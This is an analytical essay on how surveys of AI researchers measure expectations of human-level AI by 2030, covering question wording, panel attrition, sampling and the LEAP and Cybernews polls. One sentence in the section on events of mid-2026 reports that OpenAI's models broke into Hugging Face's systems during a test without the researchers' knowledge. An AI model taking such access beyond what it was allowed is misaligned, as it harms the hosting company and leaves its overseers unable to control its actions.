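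The Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But its researchers defended the design. They want to score panelists for accuracy, and the panel's vote gives them a result to score against even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that under this format even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens has to report what his peers are likely to conclude. He also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence.

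titotal accepts that scoring has value, but replies that one number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% might think rapid progress is an even bet, or might think the panel will vote more or less at random. titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking how the panel will vote. The Institute could score the second answer, and the first would show what the expert believes.

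Even if the average probability of 23% is correct, anywhere from zero to 46% of experts could have thought rapid progress more likely than not. As with the pre-2030 share, the upper limit is twice the average.

### The "slow" scenario

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the percentages, also argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slowest scenario required a great deal of progress. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and that they tend to be optimistic about AI. Panelists could not choose anything slower. If people treat the middle option as the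 normal one, scenarios that all assume a lot of progress could push their forecasts towards faster progress.

One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that best matched events, so "slow" also covered anything slower than its description. Panelists who expected some abilities to advance faster than others could judge the overall picture. He added that some people had the opposite complaint and thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question.

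The reply addresses the logic of the question but not its psychological effect. A panelist can understand that "slow" includes no progress at all and still be influenced by the description. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from an earlier study by Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question listed the odds of other unlikely events. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the LEAP scenarios had a similar effect. The Institute could test this by giving a random half of the panel a fourth, slower scenario.

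### What wording does to trends

A wording effect does not distort a trend if it stays the same from one survey to the next. Suppose 15% of researchers expect HLMI before 2030 and 5% expect FAOL before 2030. Over the next three years, both shares rise by ten percentage points. What a pair of surveys finds depends on which question each one uses:

| First survey | Second survey | Apparent change |
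|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 15% | HLMI, 25% | up 10 points |
| FAOL, 5% | FAOL, 15% | up 10 points |
| FAOL, 5% | HLMI, 25% | up 20 points |
| HLMI, 15% | FAOL, 15% | no change |

Either question reveals the real change if both surveys use it. Switching questions can double the change or hide it completely.

The effect of wording has changed over time. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so researchers' expectations seemed almost unchanged on one question and much less confident on the other. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier. The gap between them has shrunk from 104 years to 56, but the expected wait for FAOL has remained about four times the wait for HLMI. If the wording multiplies the expected wait instead of adding a fixed number of years, the same change of opinion will look about four times as large in years on the FAOL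 question.

The shift between 2022 and 2023 appears in both forms of the question. Among people who gave years, Grace and colleagues found a statistically significant change for both HLMI and FAOL (p = 0.0052 for FAOL). Among people who gave probabilities, the wait for HLMI was 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022, even though the probability form tends to produce later dates.

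Comparisons between different survey series are much less reliable. A chart joining Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey to the AI Impacts series would show the expected date moving from 2040, their overall median, to 2061 in 2016, then back to 2042 by 2024. But Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which produces earlier dates in the AI Impacts data, and their definition was easier to meet: machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sarma and colleagues attach this definition to the AI Impacts result for HLMI, which actually requires machines to beat human workers at every task. The 2019 survey by Zhang and others might have filled the gap between the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts rounds. But according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Zhang's team reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so much of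 the 2019 data is not directly comparable.

A term can also change meaning while the question stays the same. A poll that asked about "AGI" without defining it in 2020 and again in 2026 might find more researchers expecting it before 2030 only because they now use the word for less capable systems. Forecasts for specific tasks can help detect this, because the meaning of a task like "fold laundry" is unlikely to change. If the AGI date moved much earlier and the task dates did not, a change in meaning would be one possible explanation.

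The AI Impacts results show this pattern between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the task dates barely moved. But respondents saw a written definition of HLMI in both years, so their understanding of the term is less likely to have changed. They also already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier.

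## Panels that question the same people again

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can compare each person's new answer with the old one. The AI Impacts surveys don't allow this comparison because each one uses a new set of authors.

Suppose 100 researchers answer in 2023 and again in 2026, and the number who expect human-level AI before 2030 rises from 15 to 20. That could happen in very different ways:

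| | Expected it both times | Only in 2023 | Only in 2026 | Neither time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people change sides | 15 | 0 | 5 | 80 |
| Many people change sides | 2 | 13 | 18 | 67 |

A repeated survey would show a rise from 15% to 20% in both cases. In the first row, five sceptics changed their minds and nobody moved the other way. In the second, 31 people switched and most of the changes cancelled out, which would suggest that opinions are unstable or that people answer partly at random. The rise could also come entirely from newcomers to the field, in which case a panel that followed only its original members would show no change.

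Few panels have questioned the same AI experts more than once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) identifies only one earlier group that was questioned repeatedly, the people who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016.

### The 2016 respondents, three years later

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey in autumn 2019. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them with usable answers from 2016. Each of the 49 saw the same definition of HLMI and the same form of the question as before.

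Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The expected wait grew from 46 years to 57, even though more than three years had passed. But the group was very small. When the team randomly shuffled which answers counted as 2016 and which as 2019, about one shuffle in ten produced a gap at least as large.

The two forms of the question also gave different results. The 27 people who gave years hardly moved. Their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, so the implied date went from 2063 to about 2059. The 22 people who gave probabilities became much more doubtful:

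| Years ahead | Median probability, 2016 | Median probability, 2019 | Mean probability, 2016 | Mean probability, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 4% | 21% | 11% |
| 40 | 22% | 10% | 42% | 25% |

"Ten years ahead" meant 2026 in the first survey and 2029 in the second. Someone whose view had not changed would therefore have given a higher probability in 2019, but these people roughly halved theirs. Zhang and colleagues tested each half of the panel separately and got p-values of 0.03 for this half and 0.86 for the other. Running two tests makes a low p-value by chance more likely, so the usual correction doubles the smaller value to about 0.05, which is borderline.

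In 2019, hardly any of the 22 respondents expected HLMI before 2030. Their mean probability for HLMI by 2029 was 5%, so their individual probabilities added up to about 110%, and at most two of them can have given 50% or more.

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of stability. They also surveyed 289 authors who had not taken part in 2016, and this new sample put the 50% date at 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents. (Zhang's team combined the individual curves differently from AI Impacts, which reports 2061 for the same 2016 survey.) The panel's 14-year shift toward later dates was not statistically significant, which they attributed to the panel's small size. They called for larger samples over longer periods to find out whether the shift was real.

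There is some reason to think it was. The fresh sample in 2019 answered a question that set an easier standard for machines, doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should have made their date earlier, but it was two years later than the date given in 2016. If they had answered the original question, they might have given a date well after 2060, closer to the panel's.

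Forecasts of specific milestones show the same pattern, though weakly. The fresh sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones, including a bestselling novel written by AI, which moved from 2059 to 2034. Among the panel members who gave years, dates for such milestones moved later (p = 0.04). In 2019 respondents were asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", but in 2016 it had only to be feasible, so the new wording should make dates somewhat later. The fresh sample answered the new wording too and still gave earlier dates. That would fit newcomers to the field being more optimistic than the people already in it.

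The people who replied a second time were also less likely to have done their undergraduate degree in Asia (14%, compared with 29% of those who did not reply again). Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, which may be why the panel's initial forecast was four years later than that of the whole 2016 sample.

The study shows that sceptical researchers did not move towards short timelines between 2016 and 2019. It ended before the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and almost three years before ChatGPT, so their views could have changed completely since then.

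### How LEAP recruits its experts

The Forecasting Research Institute started its standing panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues explain that the Institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It chose computer scientists from the most-cited authors in AI, spread across age groups, and from researchers who had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. It also invited economists who study AI, staff of well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Invitees could recommend others, which added 172 names.

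The table shows how many people the Institute listed in each group and how many of them completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Group | Listed | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

After adding people who came by recommendation and regrouping everyone by current employer, the Institute had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 industry staff, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

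Academic AI researchers are a small part of the panel. Of the 76 computer scientists, 41 are professors, and 30 of those work at top-20 institutions. The economists include 54 professors. None of the four groups consists of neuroscientists.

The people who joined also differ from those on the invitation list. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of those invited, had ties to effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement in which risk from AI is a prominent concern. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The Institute weights respondents so that the sample matches the invitation list on these and other traits, and gives the four groups equal weight. The headline results hardly change, which suggests that these imbalances matter little for the questions in the first three waves.

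### From wave 1 to wave 8

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question asked in wave 1, about nine months earlier. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

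Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives that panelist's expected level. For example, someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 9 has an expected level of 8.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
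| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The change among experts is equivalent to each of them moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Among all matched participants, including non-experts, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

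More than a quarter of participants moved by over a point, but the share who moved up was only four percentage points larger than the share who moved down. If these shares refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 people moved up and 29 moved down. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The large changes alone are therefore not enough to show a real upward shift, though the smaller ones could add to the evidence. Some of the movement in both directions is probably noise, because few people could give the same set of probabilities again nine months later.

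Experts mostly moved towards the middle of the scale. The share who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The chance experts gave of AI reaching at least level 9 rose from 32% in wave 1 to 35% in wave 8, but this comparison uses everyone who answered each wave, so the two groups are not identical. If many experts had come to expect human-level AI within a few years, the increase at the top of the scale would probably have been larger.

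The change is also small given how much the panel had underestimated recent progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and that superforecasters and the public had done worse. The superforecasters then raised their expectations about twice as much as the experts did, while the public barely changed theirs.

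A person might wrongly predict how well AI will do on a programming test and reasonably keep the same view of its impact by 2040, because impact depends on how quickly companies and governments adopt AI as well as on what it can do. The question about 2040 therefore doesn't measure when people expect human-level AI. Someone could expect it in 2029 and still expect only a modest effect on society by 2040.

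### Dropout and practice

At most 60 of the 264 matched people can be superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts. That is at least 60% of the 339 experts who had ever completed a survey, far more than the 14% Zhang's team could match after three years. LEAP's losses came early. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between waves 1 and 2, but by only 4% between waves 2 and 3. The 23% doesn't quite fit the other figures, because with 277 experts in wave 2 it implies about 360 in wave 1, more than had completed any survey.

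Comparing only people who answered both waves prevents changes in who responded from looking like changes in opinion. But it can't show how the people who dropped out would have answered. If they were mainly people who were less interested in the subject, the rest may have followed AI more closely and changed their views more than the average expert did.

Answering the surveys may also change people's views. Each survey has five or six questions, with background information and past data, and took the median expert 44 minutes in the first three waves. At that pace, someone who completed all eight waves would have spent almost six hours thinking about the future of AI. Panelists also write explanations for their forecasts, compete for accuracy prizes, and can compare their answers with other panelists' once the Institute publishes them. By wave 8, they were probably better informed than the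 experts they are supposed to represent.

Seeing other people's forecasts could pull panelists towards the group's average. This might explain part of the rise in "technology of the century", which was already the experts' favourite level in wave 1. It might also explain most of the superforecasters' change, since their average in wave 8 (7.89) almost exactly matches the experts' average in wave 1 (7.86). It cannot easily explain the experts' rise of 0.20, because moving towards their own average would not have changed it, and moving towards the superforecasters' average would have lowered it. That rise more likely reflects new information about AI, from the surveys or elsewhere.

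### The AGI forecast

In Wave 8, panelists also gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and is easier to meet than that of HLMI.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

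The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability for each date:

- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

The overall probability reaches 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058.

These products are approximate because the median expert on one question need not be the median expert on the other. Suppose the first member of a three-person panel gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it happens, a 90% chance that it comes by 2039. The second gives 40% and 25%, and the third gives 95% and 5%. The medians are 80% and 25%, and their product is 20%. But the members' probabilities of AGI by 2039 are 72%, 10% and about 5%, so the true median is 10%. Measuring the error in the real panel's 20% would require the individual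 answers.

A gamma distribution, the kind of curve AI Impacts uses, can give a rough estimate of what these answers imply for 2030. With a shape of 1.7 and a scale of 17 years, the curve passes within about one percentage point of all three of the median expert's dates. It implies that an expert whose answers matched the medians would put the probability of AGI before 2030 at about 4%, or a little over 3% after multiplying by 80%.

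The pre-2030 share is harder to determine. Half of the experts put their 25% date at 2039 or later, so they can't belong to the pre-2030 group. The share is therefore at most 50%, but that limit is too high to be useful. The Institute could easily calculate the actual share. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Murphy and colleagues found that 23% of experts had a median forecast of AI scoring at least 90% by 2030. The median forecast for the same date was a score of 75%. To handle answers of exactly 90%, they averaged the shares calculated with and without them. The same method would work for people who give exactly a 50% chance of AGI before 2030.

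Even then, the count would be of people who expect the panel to *agree* before 2030 that AGI exists, which, as with the scenario question, depends partly on what they believe about their colleagues. The Institute has committed to three years of surveys, and the median expert's date is 24 years away, so panelists have to predict the vote of a group whose future members are unknown.

The published account of wave 8 reports results only for the experts as a whole. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. Computer scientists' AGI dates are therefore plausibly close to the overall figures, but those waves did not cover AGI dates. A separate figure for computer science professors would be very uncertain. If all 41 answered and 15% of them expected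 AGI before 2030, the sampling error would be about 11 percentage points each way.

The next two waves covered other subjects. Wave 9 covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Wave 10, held in June and July 2026, covered health, wealth and life satisfaction. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panelists in that wave made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. Those forecasts show what panelists think rapid progress would bring, but not how likely they think it is.

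Murphy and colleagues plan to start returning to earlier questions in the panel's second year, which began in June 2026. If the Institute repeats the AGI question in spring 2027, it can compare each panelist's date with the one they gave a year before.

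## Single polls of AI researchers and neuroscientists

A poll of one group, taken once, can't show a trend. But if the pollster asks respondents when they expect human-level AI, the answers show how many expected it before 2030 at the time. Some of the most widely reported polls were about something else.

### Doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. For a report on the future of the field, it invited its whole community to answer a survey and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents said their main affiliation was a university, and 19% said it was a corporate research laboratory. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

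One question was whether scaling up current approaches, by building similar systems with more data and computing power, would produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune contrasted the result with company leaders' predictions that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and presented it as support for sceptics. But the question was about a method and did not mention a date.

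A researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI before 2030. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that scaling alone will produce AGI before then. If scaling falls short, she thinks there is a 45% chance that some new method will succeed in time. Her overall probability is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.505

or just over 50%, so she belongs to the pre-2030 group. A colleague might be confident that scaling will work, but only after another fifteen years of building bigger computers. He would answer "likely" and not belong to the group.

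A researcher who doubts that scaling language models is enough, but still expects human-level AI soon, has to believe that a new method could arrive quickly. There were reasons to think so. AAAI also asked what share of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logical statements instead of patterns learned from data. About 62% of respondents said at least half. People with that view would naturally doubt that scaling is enough. But symbolic tools such as proof checkers already exist, so some of them may have expected researchers to combine these tools with language models within a few years.

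The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous. While AAAI was preparing its report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, AI companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Two respondents with the same forecast could have given opposite answers if one counted these models as a current approach and the other counted them as a new one.

The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose how public impressions of AI compare with the facts (the subject of AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*), and 31% chose embodied AI, which acts through a robot or other physical body. If the share who chose AGI was in the same range, between about 150 and 260 people answered those questions, and the sampling error would be five to seven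 percentage points each way. AAAI warns that the people who answered about embodied AI selected themselves. The same caution applies to AGI, since people with strong views on it may be more likely to answer.

In 2024, researchers in Britain surveyed more than 4,000 people who work on AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed. The statement gave no date, so someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2150 could both agree with it.

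### How many say AGI is here or close

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication that covers cybersecurity, asked 103 researchers when they expected AGI, defined as matching a well-trained person's performance on a wide range of intellectual tasks. The table converts the percentages given by Playtech into numbers of people and calendar dates.

| Answer | Share | People | Dates |
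|---|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 | Before October 2026 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 | By October 2028 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 | October 2029 to October 2031 |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% | 4 | Never |
| Any other answer | 30.1% | 31 | Later, or no view |

The 48 people in the first two rows clearly expected AGI before 2030 or thought it had arrived, so the pre-2030 share is at least 46.6%. If everyone in the "three to five years" row had a date before 2030 in mind, the share would be 66%.

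The true figure is probably near the bottom of this range, because only the first three months of the "three to five years" period fall before 2030. If the dates of the 20 people who chose that answer were spread evenly over the period, two or three of them would expect AGI before 2030, and the share would be about 49%. No answer exactly matched a date two and a half years away. If people with such dates also chose "three to five years", the period effectively began in October 2028, and the share would be about 55%. So roughly half the respondents expected AGI before 2030.

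If the 103 respondents were a random sample of published researchers, the sampling error would be almost ten points each way, so the share among all published researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%. This range does not account for any difference between the people who answered and those who did not.

The answers also don't quite correspond to a probability of at least 50%. Playtech's wording for the second row is that AGI "could" appear within two years. If Cybernews used a similar word, someone who thought this possible but unlikely might have chosen that answer.

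In their 2016 paper, Müller and Bostrom reprint votes from AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Only 9 of the 123 voters (7%) chose a date within 25 years, meaning by 2031, compared with about half in the Cybernews poll. But "every aspect" is a far stricter test than "a wide range of intellectual tasks", and 41% of the 2006 audience thought machines would never pass it. The two results suggest that opinion has changed a great deal in twenty years, but they don't show by how much.

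Cybernews also asked about methods, and 54 of its 103 respondents said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 35 respondents neither thought that AGI already existed nor expected it within five years. Even if all 35 were among those 54, that leaves at least 19 people (18% of the sample) who thought AGI needed a breakthrough and also thought it existed or was at most five years away.

This does not prove that any of the 19 expected AGI before 2030. Of the 103 respondents, 54 wanted a breakthrough and 48 gave dates that clearly fall before 2030, so the two groups need not overlap. They probably do, because they could be separate only if almost everyone who expected AGI after 2029 wanted a breakthrough. Cybernews could count the overlap from its individual answers.

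Comparing the polls' questions about methods would be a misleading way to judge whether fewer researchers now doubt current methods. The share of doubters was 76% in AAAI's poll and 52.4% in Cybernews', but another 26.2% told Cybernews only that current methods "might" be enough. Counting them as doubters raises Cybernews' figure to 78.6%, slightly above AAAI's. AAAI's respondents also had no option between "scaling is enough" and "AGI needs a breakthrough", such as steady improvement through many small ideas.

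### Comparing the poll with the expert panel

In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The median answer in the Cybernews poll was "three to five years", or 2031 at the latest. The surveys were less than five months apart, but their medians differ by about twenty years. Different definitions, different samples or recent events could explain the gap.

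The definitions are very different. LEAP's requires AI to beat top professionals at nearly all non-physical work within a cost limit, and most of the panel must agree that it does. Cybernews's requires AI only to do a wide range of tasks as well as a well-trained person, and doesn't mention cost. Twenty-three people thought existing systems had already passed the Cybernews test, which is the clearest sign that it is easier.

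Another of the panel's forecasts shows how one person could give both dates. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. During the survey, the best model METR had tested reached just over three hours.

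An expert who gave both median answers would expect AI to do a full day's programming by 2030, but not to beat top professionals in every office job until 2050. If Cybernews had asked her about a "wide range of intellectual tasks", she might well have answered "three to five years".

The definition of human-level AI can considerably change the share of respondents who expect it before 2030, even when the sample stays the same, as the gap between HLMI and FAOL showed. No survey has randomly assigned half its respondents the Cybernews definition and the other half LEAP's, so nobody knows how much of the twenty-year gap is due to the difference in definitions.

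### The effect of the sample

A survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, shows how much results can depend on who takes part. It used the demanding AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which includes physical work. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, half of the 421 participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

The survey opened around the end of 2024, about a year after the AI Impacts round in which at most 15% of respondents expected HLMI before 2030. The cut-offs differ slightly, since the AI Digest group includes people who expected HLMI during 2030. The aggregate date in the AI Impacts series also moved earlier during that year, but only by five years. The difference of about 35 percentage points between the shares must therefore come mostly from who answered.

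The AI Digest found its participants mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. They volunteered to forecast AI progress, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Epoch AI describes the participants as similar to people in the AI safety community, and they aren't a representative sample of academics.

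The 2012–13 poll is an older example of the same problem. Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to four groups, and 170 of about 550 people replied:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
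| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The overall median was 2040, although three of the four groups had medians from 2048 to 2050. People who had attended the AGI conferences were the most likely to reply and made up 42% of respondents. In every group, fewer than half expected this kind of machine intelligence before 2030.

The recruitment method matters most in the Cybernews poll and is the hardest part to judge. Anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning qualified, even if the paper had not been peer reviewed. About 44% of the respondents were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, describes how Cybernews found the 103 people, how many others it invited, or how many worked at universities, so the result can't yet be treated as a share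 of academics.

The possible effect of selection can be estimated, though. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism joined at about 2.4 times the rate of everyone else. Suppose that researchers who expected AGI before 2030 were 2.4 times as likely to answer Cybernews as those who did not, and that 30% of all published researchers held this view. Their share among respondents would be

(0.30 × 2.4) / (0.30 × 2.4 + 0.70) = 0.51

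or 51%, about what Cybernews found. If the true share were 20%, the response rate of people with short timelines would have to be four times as high to produce a result of 50%.

One comparison suggests that the Cybernews respondents were not unusually worried about AI. According to Alliancy, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In a much larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. "Catastrophe" is a looser term than extinction, and people who fear AI do not necessarily expect human-level AI soon. But if Cybernews had mainly reached people already worried about AI, its figure should have been much higher, like the one in the AI Digest survey.

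### Events between May and October 2026

LEAP's survey closed on 11 May 2026. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test and without the researchers' knowledge. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI then released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era.

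Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (9 September 2026) reports that executives and researchers at the leading companies were asking governments, rivals and other outsiders to impose restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week with a public warning about the risks. Cybernews sent out its questions about three weeks later, so respondents had probably read a good deal about AGI arriving soon.

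These events may have persuaded some researchers to shorten their timelines. But to explain the gap on their own, they would have to have changed opinion more, and faster, than any repeated survey has recorded. If 10% of published researchers would have said in May that AGI would arrive before 2030, about 40% of all researchers would have had to change their minds by October. In LEAP, only 15% raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one point in nine months, a period that also included rapid progress.

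Events could have changed what people meant by AGI more quickly. After a hint like Brockman's, some researchers may have started using the term for existing systems, which would mostly increase the number who say AGI already exists.

Some respondents do seem to have used words loosely when answering about recursive self-improvement. Cybernews described this as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then repeat the process with little human involvement. About 26% said it already existed, more than said so of AGI. They may have been thinking of the help that AI already gives its developers, and paid less attention to "little human involvement". Cybernews defined artificial superintelligence as a system far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields. This demanding definition left less room for interpretation, and only 6% thought that such a system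 existed.

The definition and the sample could therefore explain the whole gap between the panel and the poll, even if nobody changed their mind. Opinion could still have changed since May, and only the Cybernews poll covers the period after the release of Astra. To measure the effect of those months, Cybernews would have to ask the same people again, or someone would have to put its questions to a group that had already answered them before the summer.

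### Whether people with short timelines forecast better

If researchers who expected HLMI by 2030 had proved to be better forecasters, sceptics would have a good reason to adopt their view. The AI Digest survey allows a limited test of their forecasting, because participants also predicted how AI would perform during 2025. Five of the questions were about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

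Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. It says only that the first group was half of the 421 participants, or about 210 people. Between 345 and 380 people answered each benchmark question, so each group probably had 170 to 190 people on any one question.

| Group | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected HLMI by 2030 | −0.014 | 0.023 |
| Expected HLMI later | 0.059 | 0.088 |

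Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. People with longer timelines scored very slightly higher, but if the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would still appear about four times in ten (p = 0.39).

The participants as a whole forecast most of the benchmarks fairly well. For FrontierMath's mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. The median forecast was too high for a test of practical programming (88%, against 81%) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). Their revenue forecast was further off. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

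A year of benchmark scores may be a poor way to tell which timeline is right. In this survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades, because one of them thinks benchmarks are weak evidence of the ability to do real jobs. The result gives no reason to trust either group more, and a long timeline doesn't show that a researcher has failed to notice how quickly AI is improving.

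### Neuroscientists

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asked neuroscientists when they expect human-level AI, and polls of AI researchers can't substitute for one. Some of AAAI's respondents listed neuroscience as one of their fields, but the vast majority listed AI, and AAAI doesn't report the neuroscientists' answers separately. So no survey supports or contradicts the claim that more neuroscientists now expect human-level AI before 2030.

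The closest evidence concerns a different technology, whole brain emulation, which means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to work as the original did. *What are memories made of?*, a 2025 paper by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists about how the brain stores long-term memories. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that an emulation could in principle be made from a preserved brain. The median date given for emulating a human brain was about a century away.

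This is almost no evidence about human-level AI. To emulate a human brain, scientists would have to scan it in extraordinary detail, work out which details matter, turn them into equations that reproduce how living cells behave, and run the result on a computer. A company would not need to do any of this to build a machine that writes contracts or diagnoses diseases as well as a person.

A neuroscientist's forecast for brain emulation gives at most a latest date for human-level AI. If she thinks that cheap emulations of human brains will exist by 2125, she should expect human-level AI by then, because the emulations would be human-level AI. But she could also expect human-level AI in 2029 by another route. Analysts who treated emulation dates as AI timelines would find that almost no neuroscientists expected human-level AI before 2030, whatever those neuroscientists believed about AI.

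Changes in emulation dates would be equally hard to interpret. A neuroscientist might bring her date forward because a laboratory had mapped an animal's brain faster than she expected, even if her view of language models had not changed. She might also bring it forward because she had come to expect AI that could do much of the research, which would reflect a shorter AI timeline. The survey could not show which reason she had.

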